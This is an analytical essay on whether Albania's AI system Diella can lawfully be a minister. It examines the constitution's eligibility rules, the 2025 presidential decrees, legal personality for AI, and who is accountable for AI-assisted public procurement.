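# The constitutional and legal status of Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

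## What Diella is, and who may be a minister in Albania

Diella is an artificial intelligence system that the Albanian state uses to guide people through its online services. Its name comes from *diell*, Albanian for "sun". The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), and put it on the government's e-Albania portal in January 2025. At first it was a text chatbot that answered citizens' typed questions by pointing them to the right service. OpenAI's language models generate its answers. AKSHI accesses them through Microsoft's Azure cloud and steers the replies with its own scripts. A later version spoke and appeared as an animated figure in traditional costume, with the voice and face of the stage actress Anila Bisha.

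On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented his new cabinet to an assembly of his Socialist Party and named Diella as a member. He announced that the system would take over public tenders and help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", in the words that Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* reproduces. How it would do this stayed vague. Padrón Villalba (2024), in *Análisis de Diella, la ministra digital de Albania*, noted that the government had not specified a procedure, and left open whether the system would check contracts before or after the award. (She teaches commercial law at the University of La Laguna in Spain, and wrote after the announcement for a journal volume dated 2024.)

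### The rules on ministers

A prime minister's announcement alone does not make anyone a minister in Albania. The rules are in the 1998 constitution, which is available in English translation (Republic of Albania, 2016). The Constitutional Court's website has the Albanian text, Republika e Shqipërisë's *Kushtetuta e Republikës së Shqipërisë*, with amendments up to 2020. Most of the rules on the cabinet are in Articles 95 to 103, which none of those amendments changed.

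Under Article 95, the Council of Ministers consists of the prime minister, the deputy prime minister and the ministers. The president appoints the prime minister on the proposal of the majority in the Assembly, the single-chamber parliament of 140 deputies. The prime minister then has ten days to submit the cabinet's programme and composition to the Assembly for approval. Under Article 98, the president appoints individual ministers on the prime minister's proposal within seven days, and the Assembly reviews the decree within ten days. Before taking office, every member of the cabinet swears an oath before the president. Under Article 102, a minister directs a field of work "under his responsibility", and Article 80 requires ministers to answer deputies' questions within three weeks.

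The first paragraph of Article 103 sets the eligibility rule: "Anyone who has the capacity to be a deputy may be appointed a minister." The Albanian word translated as "capacity", *cilësitë*, is closer to "qualities" or "qualifications". Ministers must therefore meet the test for deputies. Article 45 gives the right to vote and to stand for election to "every citizen" who has reached 18 by election day. It excludes people whom a court has declared mentally incompetent from both rights, and bars those with a final prison sentence for a crime from standing. Article 69 lists officials who cannot run unless they resign first, including judges, prosecutors, serving soldiers, police officers, diplomats and mayors. The rest of Article 103 bars ministers from other state functions and from company boards, and gives them a deputy's immunity.

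Article 103 of Albania's constitution covers who may be a minister, but some coverage has cited Article 100 instead. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) says Article 100 requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, that is, a human being. Article 100 contains no such requirement. It deals with how the cabinet works: who sets general policy, who proposes decisions, the closed meetings, the signatures that make an act valid, and the kinds of act the cabinet issues. The part that comes closest to requiring a human is the proposing minister's signature. The Constitute Project, a database of the world's constitutions, correctly indexes Article 100 under the powers of the cabinet and Article 103 under eligibility.

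Articles 95 to 103 do not use the terms "natural person" or "human". The main textual obstacles to a machine becoming a minister are the word "citizen" and the minimum age of 18, which apply to ministers only because Article 103 uses the eligibility test for deputies. Article 19 also implies a human body, because it gives citizenship automatically to everyone "born of at least one parent" who holds it. The other provisions only imply that a minister is human, by referring to taking an oath, signing, going to prison and losing mental competence. The drafters plainly had people in mind, but they did not make being human an explicit condition.

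### Diella against each condition

Diella has no citizenship. Article 19 allows citizenship to be acquired other than by birth, for "other reasons provided by law", and Article 92 has the president grant it according to the law, but Padrón Villalba found no Albanian mechanism that would extend it to an AI. She notes that Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to the robot Sophia in 2017, though this was honorary and came without a passport. Albania could in theory rewrite its citizenship law, which would take three-fifths of all deputies, or 84 votes. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, a report for the Associated Press, writes that Rama's cabinet programme received 82 votes on 18 September 2025, two short of that threshold.

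A new citizenship law would not remove the age limit, which is in the constitution itself. Padrón Villalba points out that an AI does not have birthdays in the relevant sense, and she takes this as further evidence that the office is meant for humans. Even if Diella's age were counted from its launch on the portal, it would not turn 18 until January 2043.

Capacity is harder to establish. Article 45 presumes that adult citizens are competent and withdraws the right from those whom a court has found mentally incompetent. Diella passes on the barest reading, but only because no court has made that finding about it. Whether it has legal capacity in the wider sense, the ability to hold rights and duties in its own name, is a separate question. DW described Diella as having no legal existence, and Padrón Villalba saw no effective grant of legal personality in the appointment.

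The ministerial oath raises another objection. An oath commits the person who takes it, and a system with no duties of its own cannot make that commitment, even if it can recite the words. The constitution gives the wording of the president's oath in Article 88 but none for ministers, so there is no ministerial text to interpret. This objection rests on the purpose of an oath rather than the wording of Article 99, so it is weaker than the objection from citizenship.

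The English version of Article 103 forbids a minister to hold "any other state function"; the Albanian word, *veprimtari* ("activity"), is if anything broader. A month after the announcement, DW found the Diella avatar still on e-Albania, greeting users with simple answers. If Diella can hold a state function at all, it was then holding two, which Article 103 forbids. If the portal work is only the state's use of software, there is no breach, but the same description would fit the tender work, and Diella would not be a minister. The scope of the ban is disputed even for human ministers. When Rama, already prime minister, nominated himself as foreign minister, President Ilir Meta identified this clause as the main obstacle, and the news site Exit pointed out that Albania had no functioning Constitutional Court to settle the matter.

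Immunity follows from office and is not a condition of it, but the rules on immunity assume an office-holder whom a prosecutor can charge. Under Article 73, police may not arrest a deputy or search a deputy's person or home without the Assembly's authorisation, unless they catch the deputy committing a crime or immediately after one. Diella cannot be arrested and has no body or home to search. The protection matters a good deal to a human minister, as the dispute behind the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 8* (2026) shows. A special anti-corruption court had suspended the deputy prime minister, who was also minister of infrastructure and energy. The prime minister asked the Constitutional Court to undo the suspension and to read Article 103 as giving ministers every procedural guarantee that deputies enjoy. The Court rejected the application.

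### "Flesh or blood"

The government made the best textual case for Diella in a three-minute speech, which Rama had the avatar deliver from two large screens in the Assembly on 18 September 2025. According to Semini's report of the speech, the government argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", but of duties, accountability, transparency and service without discrimination. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* also reports the government's claim that every minister is judged by those duties, and that Diella meets them as strictly as any human colleague.

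This reading fits the text better than it first appears to. The articles on the cabinet don't mention human beings, and Article 103 begins with "anyone". A lawyer could also argue that the drafters knew how to write an exclusive rule, because Article 86 provides that "only" an Albanian citizen by birth may become president, while Article 103 has no "only". On that reading, Article 103 confirms that people who could be deputies may become ministers and leaves open whether others may too.

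That last argument fails because it would leave the paragraph without effect. If Article 103 does not limit who may be a minister, a prime minister could propose a twelve-year-old. The larger argument fails because the constitution regulates who may hold an office separately from what the holder must do. The duties in Articles 80 and 102 fall on someone who is already a minister, and being good at them does not qualify anyone for the post. An honest and capable Italian could carry out those duties well but would still be ineligible without Albanian citizenship. The same rule excludes Diella, whose lack of citizenship is acknowledged in the speech: "True I have no citizenship".

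Rama's handling of the session is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Article 80 entitles members of the Council of Ministers to speak in the Assembly on request, but Rama did not invoke it. Koha reports that he told the deputies Diella could address them only during his own speaking time, because the presidential decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. The timing could explain this, since the Assembly had not yet approved the cabinet, but the reason Rama gave was the decree.

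The constitution does not expressly ban a non-human minister. If Albania changed its citizenship law and amended the age limit, only objections based on what the constitution implies would remain.

### Would legal personality be enough?

Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert whom DW interviewed, would regard those implied objections as sufficient. He holds that the constitutional meaning of "minister" is "inseparable from a physical person and the responsibilities attached to that role", since a minister is accountable to citizens and an algorithm cannot be. On this view, amending the citizenship law would not make an algorithm eligible. His argument fills the gap that the eligibility rule leaves, but it rests on the meaning of a word rather than on any particular article. Padrón Villalba relies more on the constitution's text. She accepts that it does not expressly exclude an AI or a robot, supposes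 that the drafters took it for granted that ministers would be human, and infers that requirement from Articles 19, 45 and 103 together. She wrote before the Constitutional Court ruled on the matter in October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reports the court's finding that the use of a technological tool cannot create or transfer public powers.

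Padrón Villalba mainly asks whether the law could make an AI a person. She defines legal personality as the capacity to hold rights and obligations, exercise them and answer for the consequences. She ties it to five attributes: a name, a domicile, a nationality, the ability to act as a unit, and assets of one's own. Diella has a name. The argument for giving AI systems the other four is mostly about liability, because when a system shaped by many people causes harm, a single legal subject gives the victim someone to sue. The European Parliament suggested the idea for robots in 2017, but no legislation adopted it. Some scholars propose a limited "electronic" personality instead. Padrón Villalba thinks they confuse being a person with the rules that apply to a particular kind of person, since a company cannot marry but is still a legal person.

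She opposes legal personality for AI, even in a restricted form. She argues that the concept of a person is bound up with human dignity, and that the public would not see a grant of rights as merely technical, even if it was meant that way. She also fears that the people normally responsible for a decision could use the new entity to avoid blame. Companies are a partial counterexample to her prediction about the public, since most people deal with them without thinking they are human. But companies, unlike some AI systems, do not have faces or hold conversations, and people have already tried to marry holograms.

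Legal personality alone would probably not make an AI program eligible to be a minister. Albania's constitution already recognises legal persons that are not human, including religious communities (Article 10) and municipalities and regions (Article 111). None of them can be a minister, because none is a citizen aged 18 or over. One could argue that Article 16 removes this obstacle, because it extends constitutional rights and duties to legal persons, and the right to stand for election is among the rights in that part of the constitution. But Article 16 extends a right only so far as it fits the purposes of the legal person and the core of the right itself. Article 45 describes the holder of the right to stand as a citizen who comes of age, can lose mental competence and can go to prison. It is hard to see how the core of that right could apply to a company, or to a program with a company's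 status.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) favours giving some future systems the non-fictional personhood that humans have, rather than the fictional kind that the law confers on companies. Non-fictional personhood carries basic rights, and states recognise it by granting a legal identity. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) adds that birth or conception could not determine whether an AI counts as a natural person or an object, and that the right criteria have yet to be found. Even if they were found and Diella met them, it would still not be eligible to be a minister. A seventeen-year-old Albanian and a forty-year-old Italian are both natural persons, but neither can be a minister. Personhood of either kind might be necessary for the office, but a minister must also meet citizenship and age requirements.

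The government also could not have given Diella legal personality by itself. Padrón Villalba finds no article that lets the executive create new legal persons, and Article 94 limits the president to powers expressly granted by the constitution and the laws made under it.

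## What the presidential decrees of September 2025 did

President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees in September 2025 that mention Diella. Both make Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", but neither makes Diella a minister or gives it any other office.

### The announcement and the first decree

When Rama presented his cabinet on 11 September, he called Diella the first member of the government "who is not physically present, but virtually created by artificial intelligence", as Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* reports. The announcement had no legal effect because Rama was addressing his own party and Begaj had not yet appointed him for the new term.

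Begaj did so the next day with decree no. 331, "On the appointment of the Prime Minister". Article 2 makes Rama responsible for "the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", according to the Associated Press translation in Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). In Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, the article reads that the prime minister "shall also exercise responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence".

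The translators disagree about whether Rama was to establish a minister or a ministry, because the Albanian word *ministri* can mean "the minister" or "a ministry", depending on the grammar of the sentence. "Minister" is probably right. The Constitutional Court called Diella a "virtual minister" in its reasons on the decrees, which are quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). *Albania's Diella* (Imeri, 2025) also stresses that Rama had unveiled a virtual minister and not a minister for AI policy. The choice matters little, though, because both translations give a responsibility to the prime minister.

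The word "establishment" also counts against reading Article 2 as an appointment. The Diella chatbot had been on the e-Albania portal since January, so it did not need to be established. The decree treated the virtual minister as something Rama had yet to set up, and a president cannot appoint a minister who does not exist yet. Article 2 also does not mention public tenders, the one job Rama had announced for Diella, so any power over them would have to come from another legal act.

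Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports how the Presidency, Begaj's office, answered journalists' questions about the appointment. The reply is the closest thing to an official interpretation of Article 2. It said that Begaj had "decreed only the Prime Minister" that day and that the ministers would follow later. It also said that Article 2 "assigns the Prime Minister a specific function", in line with the Socialist Party's proposal when it put Rama forward. On Articles 102 and 103 of the constitution, which cover the duties of ministers and who may become one, the Presidency answered that the prime minister met their conditions.

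At the end of that reply, the Presidency answered a question about eligibility by pointing to Rama, whose eligibility to be in the government nobody doubted. It did not claim that Diella met the conditions. It could answer this way only because it read the decree as giving nothing to anyone except Rama.

When reporters asked Begaj on 12 September whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of describing Diella's role as a ministerial post, according to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). This is weak evidence on its own, since politicians often avoid awkward questions, but it fits the written reply from his office.

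Even if Article 2 did nothing for Diella, the Presidency's explanation leaves unclear what entitled Begaj to give Rama a "specific function". The constitution lets the majority propose a prime minister, but it does not let the majority or the president add to the job. Article 102 lists the prime minister's tasks and ends with other duties prescribed by the constitution and the laws, and a presidential decree is not a law. The opposition later used this argument in its case against the decrees.

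### The second decree

On 12 September, Diella could still have been included in the forthcoming list of ministers. The list Begaj signed on 15 September named 16 people, but not Diella. Euronews Albania explained that this was because Article 2 of the earlier decree had already dealt with Diella.

That is correct as far as the names go, but Diella does appear in the second decree. The Constitutional Court's statement of 8 October 2026, reproduced by Epoka e Re, places the mention in the second sentence of Article 1, point 1, of decree no. 333, "On the appointment of the Council of Ministers". The Albanian Government's account of the swearing-in lists the cabinet as decreed. The first entry gives Rama's name and title, then says he is also responsible for setting up and running Diella, which it calls a "virtual Ministry". (The government's English translation also uses "Ministry".) The 16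 ministers follow, each with a separate entry.

Euronews Albania's *President Ilir Meta decrees PM Edi Rama’s third cabinet* gives the 2021 list for Rama's previous government. The first point in that list consists of Rama's name and the words "Prime Minister". In 2025 Begaj kept that entry and added a sentence to it, but did not add a seventeenth minister.

Begaj already knew how to appoint a minister to a newly created post, having signed a decree in January 2024 under which Adea Pirdeni "is appointed Minister of State for Public Administration and Anticorruption". ABC News Albania's *Minister for public administration and anticorruption decreed* (2024) quotes the text, which cites Article 98, the constitution's rule on appointing ministers. That decree names Pirdeni, states the appointment and gives the title. The sentences about Diella include a name and something like a title, but their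 verb applies to Rama.

The decree on the composition of the cabinet places Diella under the prime minister's responsibilities, which makes it one of his duties rather than a fellow minister. This weakens the argument that, regardless of the form, Diella is in the cabinet because the president's decree includes the words "virtual minister" and the Assembly approved that cabinet.

The second decree, no. 333, gave Rama no task that he did not already have under the first. But it also set out the cabinet for the Assembly to approve, so repeating the sentence there meant that the deputies who voted for the cabinet also voted for a prime minister with this extra responsibility.

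### The Assembly session of 18 September

Before the vote, Courthouse News reported that it was unclear whether Rama would ask the deputies to vote on Diella's post, and that legal experts thought its official status might need more work. The opposition had already rejected the idea. Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's deputies, wrote on Facebook that the "prime minister's buffoonery cannot be turned into legal acts of the Albanian state". By then one legal act already mentioned Diella, and a second did so three days later, though only as part of Rama's duties.

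Parliament was supposed to debate the government's programme on 18 September, but the session lasted 25 minutes and there was no debate. Rama began to speak, then paused to give Diella the floor, and the avatar appeared on the chamber's screens. DW describes shouting, banging on desks and walkouts. The opposition did not take part in the vote. All 82 votes in favour came from the Socialists, who had won 83 of the 140 seats in May.

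Those votes approved the cabinet and its programme, and they were enough to put Rama and his 16 ministers in office. They could not make Diella a minister, because under Article 98 the Assembly reviews an appointment that the president has already decreed, and Begaj had decreed none for Diella. Deputies held no debate, so the session does not help explain what "establishment and functioning" means in the decrees.

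Rama gave his own reading of the decree when he justified giving Diella part of his speaking time. He said that it was "integrated into the presidential decree as part of my responsibilities", in Koha's translation. Procedurally, this was still the prime minister's speech, part of which he delivered through an avatar, as any prime minister could with a recording or a slide show.

When Rama needed a legal basis for putting Diella on the screens, he relied on his own right to speak and described Diella as one of his responsibilities. The Presidency interprets Diella's status the same way. Rama's argument is better evidence of that status than anything in the avatar's script, because he had more reason than anyone to present Diella as a full minister and a large audience for doing so. In the script, the avatar complained that people had called it unconstitutional for not being human.

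The new government took its oath the next morning. Periskopi's *Rama Presidencys Vow, New Ministers* reports a ceremony of about 20 minutes at the Presidency, which included a reading of the decree on the Council of Ministers. According to the Albanian Government's account, each member swore, with a hand on the constitution, to carry out the duty entrusted to them "as a member of the Council of Ministers". The account mentions no oath by Diella.

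### Why the accounts conflict

Sources give three different dates for the sentence about Diella, each the date of a real event. Begaj signed decree no. 331, which includes the sentence in Article 2, on 12 September, and decree no. 333, which has a matching sentence, on 15 September. Officials read out the second decree at the oath ceremony on 19 September. DW places Article 2 in the cabinet decree of 15 September, conflating the two decrees. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, dates the decree to 19 September. The words he quotes match the government's account of the swearing-in, so he probably mistook the ceremony's date for the decree's.

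Sources disagree more seriously about Diella's status. DW called Diella "officially" a cabinet minister, but noted in the same article that it was not on the list Begaj approved. The Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the decrees created a virtual ministry with Diella at its head. According to other accounts, Diella was "formally appointed" on 11 September, the day of a party meeting. Kayser-Bril, writing two weeks after the announcement, judged that Diella was "not really part of the government".

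Kayser-Bril is right about this, despite getting the date wrong. Rama's naming of Diella to his cabinet was a political act, which explains most of the headlines, but the legal appointment that should have followed never came. Zëri reports that the Constitutional Court later took the same view, finding that the two sentences affect the prime minister individually and create no new powers or structures.

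The best evidence on the other side is the government's own website. McCarthy Tétrault cites a page in its ministers section titled "Diella: Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". "Minister of State" is a real rank in Albania, held by four of the 16 people in the decreed cabinet, including Pirdeni. A reader of that page would reasonably assume that Diella had been appointed in the same way as those four.

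But neither of the two sentences Begaj signed contains the title on that page, and the prime minister's office cannot appoint a minister by publishing a web page. The page shows how the government wanted people to see Diella. The same website's account of the swearing-in mentions Diella in Rama's entry, as the decree does, and that is the description with legal weight.

### The Gent Cakaj precedent

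Rama had once before taken formal responsibility for a portfolio that someone else was going to run. In January 2019 he proposed a group of new ministers to Begaj's predecessor, Ilir Meta. Periskopi's *Gent Cakaj, Kosovo minister, the only one not decreed by Ilir Meta* reports that Meta appointed four of them but not Gent Cakaj, Rama's choice for foreign minister. Meta rejected Cakaj as not "fit" for the post, according to Euronews Albania's *Competence to appoint a minister?* (2021).

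According to Vox News' *The Constitutional Court and the case of Gent Cakaj* (2025), Rama then proposed himself as foreign minister, Meta signed the decree, and Rama delegated the minister's powers to Cakaj. He did so at a ceremony in front of the ministry's staff and foreign diplomats. The Albanian Government's record of the event includes the text, in which Rama, as prime minister and foreign minister, delegates to Cakaj "the leadership of the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs" and the task of representing the minister at home and in international organisations.

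Rama also asked the Constitutional Court who has the final say over ministers. The Court answered in May 2021 that the power to appoint and dismiss them is "shared between the Prime Minister, President, and the Assembly". Each of the three must check, within its own role, that a candidate meets the constitutional criteria.

Under that ruling, if Rama had formally proposed Diella as a minister, Begaj and the Assembly would each have had to examine whether it was eligible, and it plainly did not meet the citizenship and age rules. Because the decrees gave the responsibility to Rama, nobody had to carry out this check. The Cakaj arrangement similarly let Rama put his candidate in charge of the ministry without the president approving that candidate.

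The parallel fails because the two cases differ in what Rama had to delegate and who could receive it. In 2019 a presidential decree had made him foreign minister, with an existing ministry and a minister's legal powers. No decree in 2025 made him minister for artificial intelligence. Cakaj was also a person and a public official, who could accept the delegation, sign documents, refuse an instruction or resign. Diella can legally do none of these things, and the 2025 decrees delegate nothing to it. Nor had any president rejected Diella, so Rama was not working around a refusal.

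At most, the Cakaj case can support the idea that a prime minister may answer for a portfolio while someone else does the daily work. It does not make that person a minister. Cakaj ran the foreign ministry, but his title in the document that put him in charge of it was still deputy minister.

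## Who answers for what Diella does

The decrees made Rama responsible for Diella, so when critics object that nobody can hold an algorithm to account, the government can simply answer that Diella is a tool and the prime minister answers for it. Governments have used software to calculate pensions and issue fines for decades. If the program gets a pension wrong, the pensioner complains to the pensions office, which has to correct the mistake whether a clerk or a computer made it. The arrangement for Diella looks stricter, because the decrees name the person in charge and he is the head of the government. The Constitutional Court's finding that a technological tool cannot create or transfer public powers also supports this answer. If Diella cannot take over an official's powers, the official keeps them and remains accountable for their use.

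The defence works only if the decrees make Rama responsible in a way that an injured person can use, and they mostly don't.

### What Rama's responsibility covers

The government is politically responsible to the Assembly. Deputies can question Rama about Diella, and a majority of all deputies can vote to replace him. The decrees establish this responsibility for Diella, or at least make it explicit. Rama would have had to answer for government policy anyway, so their main practical effect is that he cannot pass questions about Diella to another minister. But his party holds a majority, so he would lose office over Diella only if his own deputies voted against him. A parliamentary question also does little for a company that unfairly lost a contract.

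Administrative responsibility applies to particular decisions. Someone must sign each decision and give reasons for it, and a different body must hear any appeal. The decrees do not assign any of these duties. Rama is responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of Diella, but that does not make him the buyer in every ministry's tenders, and a president cannot amend the procurement law by decree.

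Personal responsibility, meaning liability for damages or prosecution, also needs a legal basis elsewhere. Article 29 of the constitution rules out a conviction for anything that was not already a crime in law. The Albanian offence of violating the equality of bidders concerns officials who break tender rules to give somebody an unfair advantage, so a software fault would not by itself make Rama guilty of it. Article 44 entitles people to compensation for unlawful acts by state bodies, but they would normally claim against the state, not the prime minister personally.

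### Diella's role in tenders so far

The public record up to November 2026 does not show Diella evaluating any tenders. In October 2025, Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Thirteen months later, Rama was still describing its procurement work mostly in the future tense.

Rama described Diella's planned role in procurement in a speech on a new model of centralised purchasing, which Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* dates to 17 November 2026. The government's Media and Information Agency published the text in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would open a virtual file on each business, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. It would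 also supervise technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of offers. Diella "is being prepared", he said, to offer algorithms for every stage.

The timetable for bringing AI into procurement is unclear. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from 7 October 2026, the minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, announces a start "within the autumn". The later date is more plausible because work on the system had not begun by mid-November.

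Albanian law already calls for AI in procurement, but it does not put Diella in charge of any of it. Mazelliu, Xhaferaj and Curraj (2025) set out the rules in *Mbrojtja e të Drejtave të Njeriut në Epokën e Inteligjencës Artificiale*, a policy paper for the human rights group Albanian Helsinki Committee and the research centre SCiDEV. Law no. 16/2024, which amended the procurement law 19 months before Rama's announcement, requires "advanced" AI in the systems for electronic auctions and dynamic purchasing, a fully electronic way of buying that stays open to new suppliers. It also provides for an electronic complaints system that would use AI to suspend tenders and lift the suspensions automatically.

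These are instructions about how to build state systems, and they give no powers to a virtual minister. Mazelliu and colleagues looked for an act that did, but found only the decree of 12 September 2025 and no rules on how the virtual minister would exercise any powers. They overlooked the second decree, but it adds no such rules. Rama said in his November speech that the government had approved another procurement bill a few days earlier, and he presented it as completing Albania's alignment with EU law. Whatever the bill contains, it cannot give Diella a role until the Assembly passes it.

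### An invented tender

There is no real tender to examine, so this example is invented. A ministry wants 1,000 laptops for schools, and the new system is operating. Diella scores the offers and puts Firm A two points ahead of Firm B. It has misread Firm B's three-year warranty as one year, which lowered the firm's score by five points. Firm B has therefore lost a contract it should have won.

Erjon Curraj, who co-wrote the Helsinki Committee paper, warned of errors like this when Rama announced Diella. In Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025), he said the system "might misinterpret documents, wrongly flag a supplier, or miss signs of collusion".

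Under the procurement law, no. 162/2020 as amended, the ministry is the "contracting authority", the public body that awards the contract. Its evaluation commission compares and ranks the offers, and the head of the authority or an authorised official approves the result. If the ministry buys through the state's Central Purchasing Operator, officials there would run the procedure instead. In either case, Rama signs nothing and does not hear the appeal. Firm B can complain to the Public Procurement Commission, the state body that reviews tenders, and then go to an administrative court.

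To complain effectively, Firm B has to know why it lost. Rama says Albania has aligned its procurement law with the EU directives. The main one, Directive 2014/24, entitles a losing bidder to ask for the reasons and, if its offer was valid, to ask who won and what advantages the winning offer had. A bare score would not satisfy this. Once the ministry tells Firm B that it lost points on the warranty, the firm can point to the page that proves the mistake without seeing any code. It would be in a much worse position if the system produced an overall score and nobody could say how the warranty had affected it.

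Now suppose that the evaluation commission approved Diella's ranking without opening the offers. Formally, the ministry still made the award, the same officials signed it, and Firm B complains to the same body. But those officials now have to defend a decision they did not really make. If they cannot explain the missing points, Firm B can challenge the award for its lack of reasons as well as for the error. The officials who signed are still responsible, but their signatures no longer show that a person checked the offers.

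Data protection law is of limited use here because it protects only human beings. Article 20 of law no. 124/2024 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Albania modelled the law on the EU's data protection regulation, under which the rule can apply even when a human signs the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An Albanian court could reason the same way about a tender score. A sole trader could then invoke the right, but Firm B could not because it is a company.

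The automated complaints system could also lift a suspension by mistake. A suspension stops the ministry from signing with Firm A while the complaint is open, so without it Firm A might have the contract before anyone had looked at the warranty. Mazelliu and colleagues warn that automatic suspension could undermine legal certainty and the right to an effective remedy unless it comes with full transparency, public access to the data and human intervention when something goes wrong.

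### How large is the gap in the law?

Sokol Hazizaj, the legal expert who interprets "minister" as meaning a physical person, told DW that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service address only peripheral questions of responsibility. He said they do not define how AI may operate or who is legally accountable for it.

The invented tender suggests that he is right about rules specific to AI, but that the gap is narrower than he implies. A ministry has to run a lawful tender whatever software it uses. Most of what is missing comes earlier in the process. Somebody should have to test the scoring model before a ministry relies on it, and record how it reached each score. It is also unclear who bears the loss if the ministry acts in good faith on a system that AKSHI built badly.

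Mazelliu and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the procurement law, which calls for AI without settling who has final responsibility for its output. The principle they want appears in a methodology that the Council of Ministers approved in July 2024, under which institutions should make sure that AI systems do not replace final human responsibility. The methodology also sorts systems into four levels of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. But it is non-binding guidance, and it does not specify what must happen once an institution has classified a system as high-risk.

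AKSHI says it follows the methodology anyway. It told the researchers that it assesses the ethical and legal impact of each AI system it has integrated, classifies the risks and documents every stage so that auditors can check the work. But AKSHI has not published the assessments, so outsiders cannot judge them and Firm B could hardly rely on them. It also refused to give the researchers the costs, partly because it considered the information classified. A binding duty to assess high-risk processing of personal data takes effect in December 2026, under Article 31 of the data protection law, but it covers risks to individuals and is not a general check on how fairly a system scores companies.

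Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher, raised a more basic objection when he told Arab News that entrusting public decisions to a machine means "there is no longer accountability". The government can reply that it is not doing this. According to the introduction to Rama's November speech, technology will support every part of the process, but people will still make the decisions. Yet a week earlier, according to the headline of 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, Rama announced in Paris that the aim was public procurement "entirely with AI". The two statements are compatible if AI does all the work and a person signs at the end, as in the version of the laptop tender in which nobody opened the offers.

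Ganascia also worries that people will treat the machine as perfect and feel unable to go against it. Promising that humans will decide does not remove this worry, because officials can simply sign if they agree with Diella but have to justify overruling it. In a country with a long history of rigged tenders, overruling it may also bring them under suspicion.

Two of the government's claims about Diella conflict. Rama recommended it because it "has no cousins", meaning no relatives to favour, but that is an advantage only if officials cannot change the result. The government also claims that a human always answers for the result, which requires that officials can change it. The best solution would be to let officials overrule the system but require them to record their reasons, so that a court or an auditor could examine every departure from the score. This would meet much of Ganascia's objection,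 but it would need a binding rule, which the 2024 methodology is not.

Central control also carries a risk. Someone who could alter the scoring system could affect every tender, whereas a corrupt official can usually rig only the ones he handles. Sali Berisha, the opposition leader, asked in parliament, "Who will control Diella?" Formally, Rama does. He joked at a conference in Berlin in October 2025 that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father", according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

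### Who has had to answer so far

Two legal disputes show whom people pursue when something connected with Diella or its makers seems to have gone wrong. By February 2026, the actress Anila Bisha had brought one of them to the Administrative Court in Tirana, over the use of her face and voice. She sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a state-owned company called Apel. Tirana Times reports that she wants the court to suspend the AI "minister" until a final ruling. She accepts that she agreed to be the face of the assistant on the e-Albania portal, but says nobody asked her about a minister. She also says her contract obliged the state to protect her personal data, including her image and voice.

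The government's media agency called the lawsuit "meaningless" and welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. The judges had not ruled when Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* described the dispute shortly before 2 June 2026.

Diella has no legal personality and no money, so Bisha could not sue it and instead sued four people and institutions behind it. Rama may be one of them partly because of the decrees, though he also presented the "minister" to the world himself. Her complaint rests on what she agreed to and on the protection of her data, so she could have made it even if the decrees had never mentioned Diella.

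The other case is a criminal investigation into AKSHI's former leadership. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) suspect its former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, of violating the equality of bidders in tenders as part of a structured criminal group, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Startmag, citing the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports that investigators believe tenders went to friendly companies through pressure, threats and the illegal exclusion of competitors. Police also arrested a businessman, Ergys Agasi, in late August 2026, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*.

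These are allegations, and Karçanaj was still under investigation in November. The High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month and a ban on leaving the country. Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026) records one of those visits on 17 November, the day Rama presented Diella's future role in procurement.

The reported allegations concern how people ran tenders, not anything Diella did, so they do not test Rama's responsibility under the decrees. They matter more for the claim that software would take corruption out of procurement. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi warned in September 2025 that if a corrupt system fed Diella manipulated data, it would "merely legitimize old corruption with new software". A bidder who trusts Diella's scores also has to trust AKSHI. Prosecutors allege that leaders of the agency,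 which was supposed to help clean up public tenders, rigged them.

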